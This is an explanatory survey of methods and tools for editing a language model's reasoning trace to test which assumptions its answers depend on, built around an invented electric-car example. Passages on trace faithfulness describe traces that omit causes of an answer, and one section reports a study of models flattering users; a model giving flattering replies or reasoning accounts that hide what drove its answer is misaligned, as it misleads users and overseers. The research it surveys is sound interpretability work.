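# Inspecting and Editing a Language Model's Reasoning Trace to Reveal Its Assumptions

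## What a reasoning trace is and what editing one can show

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its answer and then reads as it continues. For example, a model asked whether a household should buy an electric car may write a page of estimates and arithmetic before its recommendation. Most of the trace is ordinary language, so a person can read it and change a line they disagree with. Such a change is called a counterfactual edit, and its purpose is to find out what the model would have concluded if the trace had been different. Generating the answer again from the edited trace is called a re-run.

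Asking a model to write out its steps began as a prompting technique. According to *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026), models did better on multi-step problems when a prompt asked for intermediate steps, and developers later trained models to write them, which produced the "reasoning models" now in use. Many researchers also came to treat the steps as an explanation of the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025, and found that 21.7% had a method or a safety argument that depended on the trace reflecting the model's internal computation. Editing the trace is one way to check part of that assumption.

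### How a model writes a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Hugging Face's tutorial *Generation with LLMs*, the model takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and feeds the longer sequence back in, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. Chat works the same way. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that the software turns the user's and assistant's messages into one long sequence, with special tokens to show where each message starts. The question, trace and answer are therefore parts of a single text, and the model processes a sentence that a person has put into the trace the same way as a sentence it wrote itself.

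Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues put this formally. Write Q for the question, C₁, C₂, …, C_K for the tokens of the trace and A for the answer. The probability of a whole trace is then a product, with one factor per token:

p(C₁, …, C_K | Q) = p(C₁ | Q) × p(C₂ | Q, C₁) × … × p(C_K | Q, C₁, …, C_K₋₁)

The model draws its answer from p(A | Q, C₁, …, C_K), where Q is the question and C₁, …, C_K is the trace. Because the answer is conditioned on the trace, the trace can influence it. But the answer is also conditioned on the question, so the model could answer from the question alone and ignore the trace.

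*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that models need the trace for hard problems because of the design of the Transformer, the network behind nearly all leading models. A Transformer processes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only upward through the stack. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. On a problem with few enough steps to fit within the layers, a model may write a trace without needing it.

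The choice of each token usually involves chance. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, as Hugging Face's *Text generation strategies* explains. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so any token with a probability above zero can come up. One early draw can change the rest of a trace, because every later token depends on it. The same question can therefore produce many different traces, and sometimes different answers. For this reason, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is an inadequate basis for claims about what caused an answer.

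Their alternative is resampling, which means drawing many rollouts from the same point in a trace and counting how often each answer follows. A rollout is one complete continuation from that point through to the answer. The counts estimate the probability of each answer given the question and the trace so far, averaged over all the ways the trace might continue. These probabilities can change considerably as the trace proceeds. In one trace from Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues, 12 was the most likely answer at first, but 18 overtook it as the reasoning went on. Someone who read only the final answer would miss this change. Resampling takes a lot of compute. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) drew 100 rollouts at each sentence, for traces that averaged 144 sentences.

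### An example: should the household buy the electric car?

The following trace is invented, and so are its figures. A household has told a model that an electric car costs 4,000 euros more than the petrol car it is considering, and that the electric car saves 0.06 euros per kilometre. It has not said how far it drives. The model writes:

1. The electric car costs 4,000 euros more.
2. It saves 0.06 euros for every kilometre.
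3. Assume 15,000 km a year for five years.
4. The saving is 15,000 × 5 × 0.06 = 4,500 euros.
5. That is more than 4,000 euros, so the electric car is the better buy.

Each numbered line is a step, a unit of the trace that is usually a sentence or a short paragraph. The yearly distance and the number of years in step 3 are stated assumptions, meaning premises written out in the trace. The advice depends on the distance. Over five years the saving is 0.30 euros for each kilometre driven per year, so the electric car pays for itself only above 4,000 / 0.30, or about 13,333 km a year. At 10,000 km a year the saving falls to 3,000 euros, and the advice should reverse.

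The size of an edit matters as well. Someone who changed 15,000 to 14,000 would get a saving of 4,200 euros and the same advice as before, and might wrongly conclude that the distance didn't affect the advice.

The trace also omits resale value. Comparing the cars only on price and running costs assumes that both lose the same amount of value over the five years. This is an unstated assumption, a premise that the conclusion needs but the trace leaves out. It matters here because the electric car comes out ahead by only 500 euros. If it lost 1,000 euros more in value than the petrol car, the household would end up 500 euros worse off with the electric car. The trace has no line about resale value to edit, so a person who wants to test this premise has to think of it first and write it in.

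This arithmetic about cars shows what should follow from the premises, but a model may do something else. To learn whether the model's advice depends on the 15,000, someone has to make the edit and run the model again.

### Two ways of re-running

Suppose the person changes 15,000 to 10,000 in step 3. One option is to keep steps 4 and 5 unchanged and ask the model only for a new answer. Hippo, a prototype presented in *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025), works roughly this way. Users revise the reasoning, the software puts the whole updated text back between the tags that mark a model's reasoning, and the model writes a new response based on it.

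In the car example, this leaves the trace inconsistent. Step 3 now says the household drives 10,000 km a year, but step 4 still gives a saving of 4,500 euros and step 5 still recommends the electric car. If the model recommends the electric car again, the result is hard to interpret. The model may not have used the distance at all, or it may have copied the old total or repeated the old recommendation. Hippo's users can also regenerate or rewrite other parts of the reasoning, which helps if they notice the conflict.

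Leftover text of this kind can carry an answer by itself. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) looked for the steps that five reasoning models needed for mathematics problems. They first removed every step that was enough on its own to yield the correct answer, such as a line that just states the result. They then removed whatever they could from the part of each trace leading up to the answer. With their best method, the steps that had to stay made up 18% to 31% of that part on average, depending on the model and the problem set. When so much of a trace can be removed, a model has many ways to reach the same answer despite one altered line, as long as the other lines remain.

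The other option is to cut the trace after the edited step and let the model continue reasoning. The model then sees steps 1 and 2 and the new step 3, and writes its own step 4. If it uses the figure in the new step 3, it arrives at 3,000 euros and advises against the electric car. Lanham, Chen and colleagues already used this method in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* when they put mistakes into traces. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, prefer it to showing the model the full altered trace and asking for the answer in a separate turn, because in a new turn the model can solve the problem afresh from the question.

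Cutting and continuing relies on prefilling, in which someone supplies the first part of the model's output and the model continues from there. With open models, the choice between the two ways of re-running can depend on one setting. Many reasoning models keep the trace and the visible reply in separate fields. Hugging Face explains that text prefilled into the reasoning field leaves the reasoning open, so the model continues it. Text prefilled into the reply closes the reasoning before generation starts. Some tools get a similar effect through conversation alone. In *Co-CoT* (2025), a user can tell the model to revise step 2 under a different assumption, and the framework regenerates the affected steps and continues the chain.

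When the model continues from an edited trace, it samples a new ending at random, so its advice might have changed even without the edit. Researchers can check for this by cutting the original and edited traces at the same place and sampling many continuations from each, since one from each could not rule out chance. If, for example, 90 of 100 continuations from the original step 3 recommended the electric car and only 15 of 100 did so after the edit, chance would be a poor explanation.

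Another method is to cut the trace and make the model answer without further reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues compared this with resampling everything after the cut, and found that it gave more importance to calculations and less to plans and changes of course. Their explanation is that a plan may reliably lead to a calculation the model has not yet written. If the model has to answer before writing that calculation, the test misses the plan's contribution. In the car example, a model made to answer straight after step 3 would have to do the multiplication without writing it down, and might get the answer wrong for that reason alone.

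### Three questions about a trace

People who edit traces are often after different things, and three questions are worth keeping apart.

Some traces are post-hoc reasoning, which the model writes after the conclusion is settled. Almost any substantial change to a trace's text can help show whether the text affects the answer, and researchers have standard tests for this. The effect varies by task. Jia and Mu found that models mostly ignored a corrupted step on easy problems and followed it far more often on hard ones.

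*Does this premise affect the answer?* Testing this requires a specific edit, such as changing the mileage from 15,000 to 10,000 and leaving everything before it unchanged. Barez and colleagues call this causal relevance. An assertion is irrelevant to the answer if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer the same. The answer can depend on the text of the trace without depending on this premise. For example, it might depend heavily on step 5 but not on the mileage.

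A more ambitious question is whether the trace is a complete account of how the model reached its answer. A faithful trace accurately represents the process that produced the answer. For Barez and colleagues, this requires that the premises be relevant, that the conclusion depend on the reasoning, and that the trace disclose every critical cause. They also include soundness, meaning valid reasoning, but don't strictly require it, because a trace can accurately report a model's bad reasoning.

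An edit can address the questions about the text and the premise, but it cannot settle the question about completeness. In the car example, suppose the household had mentioned in passing that it rather likes electric cars, and this remark led the model to assume 15,000 km instead of 10,000. The trace doesn't mention the remark. If someone changes 15,000 to 10,000 and the advice flips, the edit correctly shows that the distance matters. But it doesn't reveal the remark that led the model to choose that distance, and its success may even make the trace look more trustworthy than it is.

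Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, make the same point in general terms. They call a trace necessary if disturbing it changes the answer, and complete if an observer who has the trace would learn almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt. Completeness means that I(P; A | C), the information that the prompt P and the answer A still share given the trace C, is close to zero. Neither property implies the other, so a trace can be necessary and still omit something in the prompt that matters. An editor can write a suspected influence into the trace and see what happens, but that tests only the influences somebody has thought of. Lanham and colleagues meant each of their tests to rule out one kind of failure, not to prove a trace faithful.

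Researchers disagree about how complete a trace needs to be. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation in words is a compression, so readers should not expect it to list every factor. On this view, a trace has enough detail if an outside observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction, and a trace that leaves out a cue may be incomplete without being unfaithful. Barez and colleagues partly agree, since they ask a trace to report only the critical causes, not every internal computation. The five-step trace, which omits the household's remark, meets the first standard but not the second. A reader could correctly predict from it that the model recommends the electric car, but would not know that the advice might have been different if the household had not mentioned its tastes.

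## Dividing a trace into steps and marking its assumptions

The electric car trace was numbered, with one sentence per step. A real trace is long, continuous text, so someone has to decide where each step starts, what it does, which earlier steps it relies on, and which of its claims are assumptions. Software now does most of this work, usually by giving the trace to a second language model. These decisions affect what a person can later find and edit.

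### Where one step ends and another begins

The simplest rule is to split at line breaks, as Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) do in *ReTrace*. Bogdan and colleagues split by sentence instead. They argue that sentences are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several steps. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a parser that searches for words marking a turn in the argument, such as "Therefore" and "However", and merges any fragment shorter than 100 characters. Splitting by topic takes more judgement. In *ReasoningLens* (2026), a language model cuts the trace into consecutive spans that each make sense on their own, which the reader sees as a hierarchy.

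A division that suits reading may not suit editing. Step 3 of the car trace, "Assume 15,000 km a year for five years", puts two assumptions in one sentence. Someone who rewrites the whole sentence could change both and not know which one changed the advice. The 100-character rule would work even less well here, because all five steps are shorter than 100 characters and step 3 would end up in the same unit as some of its neighbours.

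The paper on the parser compares the parser's boundaries with those chosen by another model, GPT-5 Mini, on difficult science questions. For traces from one small reasoning model, the two agreed 91.5% of the time, so the parser's rule divides these traces in much the same places as the language model, with less compute. However, a step they agree on can still contain several premises.

### Labelling what each step does

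After splitting the trace, we can label each piece by its purpose. Bogdan and colleagues used eight labels and had GPT-4o label every sentence. The examples in this table are invented to fit the car question.

| Label | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Restates the problem | "They want to know which car is cheaper overall." |
| Plan generation | Decides how to proceed | "I'll compare the extra price with the savings." |
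| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact or a detail of the problem | "The electric car costs 4,000 euros more." |
| Active computation | Calculates | "15,000 × 5 × 0.06 = 4,500." |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt or turns back | "Wait, they haven't said how far they drive." |
| Result consolidation | Gathers intermediate results | "So they save 4,500 euros and pay 4,000 more." |
| Self checking | Verifies an earlier step | "75,000 km × 0.06 is 4,500. Correct." |
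| Final answer emission | Gives the answer | "The electric car is the better buy." |

In their mathematics traces, 32.7% of sentences were computation, 20.1% were fact recall, 15.5% were planning and 14.0% were handling of uncertainty. Final answers made up 0.7%.

The scheme has no label for assumptions. "Assume 15,000 km a year" might be labeled fact retrieval, although the household never gave that figure, or plan generation, because it determines how the reasoning continues. Neither label would show that the model supplied the number. The scheme suits mathematics problems better than advice, because those problems usually contain every figure the solver needs.

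### ReTrace

Felder and colleagues built a complete system of this kind for traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The software numbers the lines of a trace, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, groups consecutive lines into four phases: defining the problem, reaching a first solution, checking and refining it (which some traces skip), and deciding on the final answer. Gemini also applies 12 finer labels, such as "Define Goal" and "Try Alternative", and writes a summary of each group. The software then puts the original lines back under the summaries and draws the result as nested boxes or a timeline. Readers see the summaries first and can click through to the original lines.

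In a test, 18 people each read three traces, one as plain text, one in the box view and one in the timeline view. Researchers who did not know which display a person had used graded the participants' summaries of the model's strategy. The median grade was 1.5 out of 2 with either view and 1.0 with plain text. Participants reported a lower workload with the boxes than with plain text, and 17 of the 18 preferred one of the views. Participants also estimated how much of the trace was spent on checking far more accurately with the views, but the views displayed that share. Neither view made people better at judging whether the answer was right. Of the 18 participants, 17 judged correctly with plain text, 17 with the boxes and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy, which left little room to improve.

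Felder and colleagues acknowledge that the second model can misread the trace, which is one reason they link every group back to the original lines. Their worked example, a school problem about Betty, a girl saving for a wallet, seems to contain such an error. Gemini labelled one passage "Correction", which the scheme defines as fixing an assumption or a calculation. The passage recalculates every figure and gets the same results, so "Re-examine" would have been closer. Later in the same trace, DeepSeek-R1 counts money that Betty's family has promised as money she will have. This is a stated assumption, but none of the 12 labels would mark it as one.

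### Drawing links between steps

Many tools also draw arrows from each step to the later steps that rely on it. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* uses a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict the type of dependency between every pair of steps and its strength from 0 to 10. A 40-step trace has 780 pairs. Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o list the earlier sentences that each sentence uses, in the same pass as the labels.

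An arrow of this kind shows the second model's interpretation of the text. An arrow from step 3 of the car trace to step 4 means that the second model marked the calculation as using the assumed distance. Nobody has changed the distance to see whether the calculation changes too. The instructions can also affect which arrows the second model draws. Bogdan and colleagues' prompt told GPT-4o to make sure that a path led from earlier sentences to the final answer, which could have led it to draw such a path even through post-hoc reasoning. The same study separately measures links between sentences by experiment.

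An interpretation of the trace may be enough for finding mistakes in its argument, because the reader mainly needs to know which claims are supposed to support which. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that combines automatic error detection with diagrams of these links. In the paper's user study, people understood long traces and located faulty steps better with the tool than with plain text.

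The reasoning model can also write the structure itself. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) gives the model one worked example in which tags mark each part of the trace. The trace opens with the facts and questions taken from the problem. Each later step has a goal, its premises and a partial result, with enough context for a reader to check that step on its own. Tags can include the numbers of earlier parts, so a reader can click on a premise and see everything it depends on.

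"Premise" is a broad category here, and in one of Schröppel's examples it includes a small sum that refers back to an earlier part. In the car trace, the 4,000 euros and the 15,000 km would both be premises. A reader could tell them apart by their references, since the price would refer back to a fact in the question and the distance would have no reference. But the model writes these references as part of its output, and it can cite a step that had no effect on it or omit one that did.

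On a standard set of school mathematics problems, a large model was about as accurate with the tagged format (95.9%) as with an ordinary trace (95.3%), but its output was about three times as long. Schröppel then had 80 people check and correct a model's answers to four problems, two of which the model had got wrong. The 37 who saw the tagged format rated it easier to use and more useful than the other 43 rated the ordinary trace. But they judged only 62% of answers correctly, against 68% with the ordinary trace, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 13 of the 37 recognised a wrong answer, compared with 24 of the 43. The groups are small, but there is no sign in these results that the structure helped people catch errors. Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefit.

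### Picking out the assumptions

Some tools list assumptions separately. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) paired the code for each step of a data analysis with assumptions that the user could edit. Hippo, the prototype for revising a model's reasoning, also flags assumptions.

Unstated assumptions are harder to list, because every text leaves out an unlimited number of things. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) includes a prompt that addresses this problem in AI-written research reports. The model must separate choices the report states, settings visible in the log of its queries, choices the analysis needed but never specified, and decisions that remain unknown. It must support its findings with exact quotations, and it may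 not count a missing analysis as an assumption. By this test, the list for the car trace should include resale value, which affects the comparison of total costs, but not the car's colour.

*Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) reports interviews with five professionals who make or recommend business decisions in banking, marketing, consulting, construction and finance. Three wanted to see assumptions, uncertainty and alternatives laid out. One of them, looking at an estimate of 34–42%, asked how the number was produced and whether the model had hallucinated it. Compared with the traces they had seen in chatbots, all five preferred a draft design that sorted the reasoning under headings such as purpose, assumptions and consequences.

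The system that followed, Criticality, lists assumptions as items the user can edit or switch off. It checks each one against a report the user has supplied and switches off those that the report contradicts or barely supports. Only the items left on go into the next stage of reasoning, so the list affects what the model writes afterwards. Thirteen people used both Criticality and ChatGPT 5 Pro, and raters who did not know which system had been used judged the decision rationales written with Criticality to be better. But the two systems differ in many ways, so the result cannot be attributed to the assumptions list alone.

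### Asking a model what it assumes

A more direct method is to ask the model what it assumes. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) did this to study social sycophancy, in which a model affirms users excessively, for example by telling someone who behaved badly that they did nothing wrong. They asked models to give the three descriptions of the user they considered most likely and, separately, to score the user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, such as whether the user wants validation. On questions that tend to draw sycophantic replies, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions.

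A model's description of its assumptions is itself new text, which might have nothing to do with how it answers. Cheng and colleagues tested for a connection inside the network. For each dimension, they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the score from the model's internal activity:

score ≈ v · h̄ + b

Here h̄ is one layer's average activity over the prompt's tokens, b is a constant, and v is the direction in which the activity changes as the score rises. They then pushed the activity along v while the model wrote its reply, replacing h with h + αv. A positive α strengthens the supposed assumption, and a negative α weakens it.

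The replies mostly changed as predicted. Strengthening assumptions such as "the user wants validation" made replies more validating, and weakening them made replies less so. Adjusting sycophancy directly worked about as well but lowered the overall quality of the replies much more, which fits the idea that the assumptions come earlier in the process. Contrary to the prediction, strengthening the assumption that the user wants objectivity made replies more evasive. The effects on factual questions were weak.

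This is better evidence than a self-description alone, but it does not show that the network represents the assumption in the form the words suggest. Cheng and colleagues say that the directions may capture correlated features of language or reflect some unidentified factor. Many of their probes used one model's scores to label another model's activity, such as GPT-4o's scores of the user for activity inside Llama. Asking for scores can also change the behaviour under study, since models sometimes gave more sycophantic replies just after scoring the user than they did without being asked.

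### Comparing many traces

To see which assumptions change from run to run, a researcher can sample hundreds of traces for the same question, cut them into short fragments and group the fragments that mean the same thing. Software converts each fragment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups fragments whose embeddings are close. Each trace then becomes a sequence of these groups. For the car question, the researcher might find that nearly every trace contains an assumed yearly distance but only a fifth include resale value. The researcher could then check whether the advice differs when resale value appears. If it does, editing a trace could help test whether resale value is the reason, because traces that include it may differ in other ways too.

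Grouping can also introduce errors. If the software merges any two fragments that look alike, a chain of small differences can put unrelated claims in one group, so it is safer to require that all members resemble each other. Even then, fragments that assume 10,000 km and 15,000 km may be grouped together, which would hide the difference that reverses the advice, so the researcher has to extract the figures separately.

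Comparing runs also cannot flag a premise that every run shares. In *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*, Hammad and Nojiri (2026) asked a model to write particle physics code that selects certain collision events and plots a mass between 100 and 250 GeV (a unit of particle mass). In nine of ten runs, the code treated the plot's range as a selection rule and discarded every event outside it, which left 1,205 events. The tenth run kept 1,777. A larger model made the same assumption in all ten runs, so comparing them would not have revealed it. Such agreement is less surprising because the settings removed most of the randomness.

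Hammad and Nojiri also had a second model reconstruct what the code did and a third compare this with the instructions. Neither model caught the unrequested selection in any of the nine runs. In another analysis, the second model reported definitions of two objects that the code did not define, and it did so in all ten runs. Checking the instructions for gaps beforehand produced mostly false alarms. Of the 208 ambiguities that a model reported, 47 were choices the instructions had left open, while 143 were already settled in the text. Hammad and Nojiri could count these mistakes because they had the code and the instructions to check against. When a second model finds a link or an assumption in a reasoning trace, the closest equivalent check is to edit the step and run the original model again.

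## Tools that let a user change a step and get a new answer

Researchers have built several prototypes that let a person edit a model's reasoning on screen and get a new answer. People might use them for steering, which means getting an answer that suits them better, or for diagnosis, which means finding out what the original answer depended on. To steer, a household that drives 10,000 km a year would correct the 15,000 in step 3 of the car trace and stop once the advice fitted its case. To diagnose, the household might change the figure even if 15,000 were right, and it would learn something whether or not the advice changed. The papers on these tools mostly test steering, but some of their results are easy to mistake for diagnosis.

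### How Hippo turns a trace into a tree

Pang and colleagues introduce Hippo with the question "Where should I travel to during the spring break?" DeepSeek-R1 writes the trace, and GPT-4o groups the text into themes and marks the topics and branches within them. In the paper's example, a topic about catering to different preferences has branches on beaches, Hawaii and cities with cultural attractions. Hippo shows the resulting tree one node at a time, with each topic followed by everything under it.

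GPT-4o, which is instructed to look for uncertainty, preferences and personal experiences, also flags nodes where the user could help. One flagged node in the spring break tree is "Wait, what is the user's budget? I should include some budget-friendly options too." The tree stops there until the user gives a budget or skips the question, and a reply produces a follow-up node. An early version stopped at every node, which took too much of people's attention. The software also drops questions that closely resemble earlier ones.

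These instructions work best for assumptions that are worded with doubt. In a car trace, "Wait, they haven't said how far they drive" would probably be flagged, but "Assume 15,000 km a year for five years" might not be. Resale value can't be flagged because it has no node. The tree can also stop where the user has nothing to add. A neuroscientist who asked Hippo how the brain consolidates memories reached a flagged node where the model was "a bit fuzzy" on one mechanism, and didn't feel like giving input there.

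The user can rewrite or regenerate any node, delete it along with its branch, or add a new one by typing a prompt. Someone who dislikes beaches might delete a branch about them and add one about train journeys. After the edits, DeepSeek-R1 writes a new answer from the whole edited trace. GPT-4o then matches each paragraph of the answer to the node that best supports it, so that hovering over a sentence highlights a node.

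After an edit, later steps can still depend on the old premise, as the leftover total does in the car trace. Deleting a branch may not remove all of these steps, because the tree groups steps by topic, and steps that depend on the same premise may be in different branches. In the car trace, the assumed mileage could be in a branch about driving habits and the calculation that uses it in a branch about costs.

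The highlighted links don't reveal such dependencies either, since Pang and colleagues acknowledge that they reflect similarity of meaning, not cause and effect inside the model. (The online viewer for *Thought Anchors*, by contrast, displays links that come from experiments on the model.)

### What people did with Hippo

Pang and colleagues had 16 people use both Hippo and a plain-text version that also let them edit the trace. The participants worked on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food without asking. After looking at the model's original and revised answers, they rated each system on seven-point scales. In this table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of system had no effect on the rating.

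| What participants rated | Plain text | Hippo | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning steps | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Layout | 3.44 | 6.00 | 0.009 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in their own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Willingness to use it in future | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |
| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | 0.135 |
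| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

The first five differences are significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, but making nine comparisons raises the risk that at least one passes by chance. A strict correction would lower the threshold to about 0.0056, and only the differences in control and in making sense of the topics would meet it. Awareness rose by about a point and a half, which is large, but the evidence for that rise is weaker. With only 16 participants, a modest effect on satisfaction or caution could easily have gone undetected. Seven people became more cautious with Hippo and seven became less so, which the average for caution doesn't show. One participant trusted the final answer more because they expected it to match the feedback they had given.

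All 16 people responded to flagged nodes and regenerated or added some text, but they rarely edited the tree unless Hippo prompted them to. In the plain-text version, only four people typed in their own experiences or opinions, and the rest deleted text or changed nothing. One of them knew they could edit but said, "I don't know where to start." Another saw no reason to change reasoning that made sense.

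That attitude is sensible for someone who wants a better answer, but it makes diagnosis harder. A reader who finds 15,000 km a year plausible has no reason to change it, even though the advice about the car depends on it. The flags in Hippo help readers decide where to start, but they mark places where the model lacked information about the reader, which may not be where a change would most affect the answer.

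### Whether people noticed the assumptions that mattered

The awareness score measures how far participants agreed with the statement "I was aware of the assumptions in the reasoning process." Nobody checked which assumptions participants had in mind or whether the answer depended on any of those assumptions. Pang and colleagues say they did not systematically analyse how the model behaved after users gave feedback.

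One participant added that their friend tended to "gaslight a little", and the new answer included advice on what to do if the friend did so. The model very probably took this from the participant's note. But this doesn't show that the original advice had assumed an honest friend, or that it would have been different without that assumption. To show that, someone would have to check whether the note changed the main recommendation, to confront the friend or not, and repeat the comparison enough times to rule out chance.

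Readers may not be good at telling which earlier sentences in a trace influenced a later one just by reading it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using traces that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, wrote for 15 school mathematics problems. They picked a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model generate the target again with random sampling turned off. A language model then judged whether the meaning had changed. Eighty people, all with university degrees, answered 50 questions. Each question asked which of four earlier sentences had changed the target when deleted.

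Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%, and nobody got half the questions right. On the 25 questions where at least half of them agreed on an answer, the most popular choice was correct only 40% of the time. People did better on DeepSeek-R1's traces (38%) than on Qwen3's (21%). Neither taking longer over a question nor having a technical background helped.

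This result is a warning for anyone who reads a trace to find out what mattered, but the test only covered which earlier sentence affected a later one, not which assumptions the answer depended on. In one question, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that affected it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting an earlier line that gave the length of a sprint had no such effect, probably because the model could still read the length in the question. A participant who picked the line about length would have been wrong about what affected the model's next sentence, but right that the final answer depends on the length of a sprint. Neither this study nor Pang and colleagues' tested whether people can identify the assumptions that a piece of advice depends on.

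### Removing what followed from the old step

Some tools avoid Hippo's problem of leftover text by discarding the later steps. *Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) draws the trace as a graph with one node per step. Users can flag a step they doubt, which keeps it on screen but leaves it out of what the model reads next. They can also prune a step, which removes it and everything downstream. An ordinary trace forms a single chain in this graph, so pruning a step removes every later step, including any that did not rely on it.

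The user can also graft a new step onto an earlier one. The software then builds a prompt from the valid steps up to that point and the user's step, and the model continues from there. In the car example, the user would prune step 3, which also removes steps 4 and 5, and graft "Assume 10,000 km a year for five years" onto step 2. Schröppel's tool similarly generates a new response from the user's feedback and the steps up to the correction.

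Pather and colleagues tested Vis-CoT with Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open model from 2023. They report that accuracy rose from 74.8% to 91.7% on school mathematics, from 79.5% to 94.1% on yes-or-no questions that need several steps, and from 68% to 92% on planning tasks. Users made about two changes per task. In the comparison condition, people could read the trace but could only accept the answer or regenerate the whole solution.

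These results are weak evidence that editing improves a model's reasoning, because the people making the edits could work out the right answer themselves. No group solved the problems without the model, so the study cannot separate the user's contribution from the model's. The study divided 24 participants between the conditions, and the paper reports no significance tests. Its reference list also gives the wrong authors for several well-known papers, including Lanham and colleagues' study of faithfulness, which is another reason for caution.

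In the paper's case study, a farmer has 15 cows and 23 chickens, sells 6 cows and buys 8 chickens, and the model must work out how many legs are on the farm. It correctly counted 36 legs for the cows and 62 for the chickens, a total of 98, but then added two for the farmer and answered 100. The user pruned the step about the farmer, which also removed the final total, and accepted the 98 that remained. This took under 15 seconds and gave the right answer, but the model did not run again, so the user did not learn how it would have continued without the farmer's legs.

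In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine direct editing with automatic clean-up. They found that flawed traces usually begin correctly, go wrong in the middle and carry the error into a later part whose general strategy may still be sound. Users mostly fix the middle and may leave the rest. The software therefore compares the edited trace with the original, puts the user's changes in bold and deletes what comes after them, except section headings. It also strips filler phrases and masks numbers in the unedited text, because a model given text too close to its first attempt may repeat its old solution. Another model can then rewrite the result as a shorter prompt.

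The model answered 54% of 20,000 hard mathematics and science questions correctly on its first attempt. One round of corrections raised this to 65% when they were sent as ordinary chat messages and to 75% when they were made by editing the trace. In most of the tests, software with access to the reference solutions, rather than users, made the corrections, so the comparison measures how well a model uses a correction from someone who already knows what is wrong.

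The advantage over Hippo's approach was much smaller. In a separate comparison, Zhou and colleagues' method reached 91.8% after two rounds and 96.8% after five, while Pang and colleagues' interactive reasoning reached 90.5% and 96.1%. Leftover text may therefore matter little to someone who keeps correcting the model until it gives the right answer, but it matters more in diagnosis, where nobody knows the right answer beforehand and a single unchanged line can hide the effect of an edit.

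### Laying out the choices as separate steps

Tools with editable steps existed before reasoning models. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022) divides a task into separate calls to a language model, each with its own prompt, and passes the output of one call to the next. One of its chains rewrites blunt feedback on a presentation. The first call extracts the problems, such as too much text on the slides. The next suggests improvements for each problem, and the last combines everything into a friendly paragraph. Users can edit the text passed between calls or change how the calls connect.

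This gives the user a kind of control that a reasoning trace does not. The last call receives only the problems and the suggestions, so if the user deletes a suggestion, the model can't copy it from elsewhere, though it could still come up with the same idea again. In a study with 20 people, Wu and colleagues found that participants produced better results with the chain than with a single text box connected to the same model about 82% of the time. Participants also investigated problems by trying different versions side by side to see the effects on later steps, and by running steps separately to find where an unexpected output came from. However, they learned how a chain designed by people behaved, which may differ from how the model would handle the whole task in one go.

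*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent system, for questions with no single right answer. A chatbot asked "Should we fear death?" may answer that fear is natural but not useful. It has then replaced the question with a narrower one, whether fear is useful, without asking the user. The system turns such hidden choices into decisions for the user. Its name comes from multiverse analysis in statistics, in which researchers analyse the same data under many reasonable combinations of choices to see how the conclusion varies.

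The system represents an answer as the end of a path:

s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ

Here s₀ is the question, each arrow is a step that adds a commitment, and sₙ is the answer. In the paper's simplified example, the user might begin by asking what death takes away, and then decide that it takes away all the experience the person would otherwise have had. This path leads to the answer that we should fear death because it deprives us of everything we might have experienced. Another user might begin with what it is like to confront mortality, and conclude that death gives life its urgency and that fearing it is a misunderstanding. Users can go back and choose differently, or trace two answers back to the decision where their paths split. The trees for philosophy questions contain 60 decisions and 140 answers on average.

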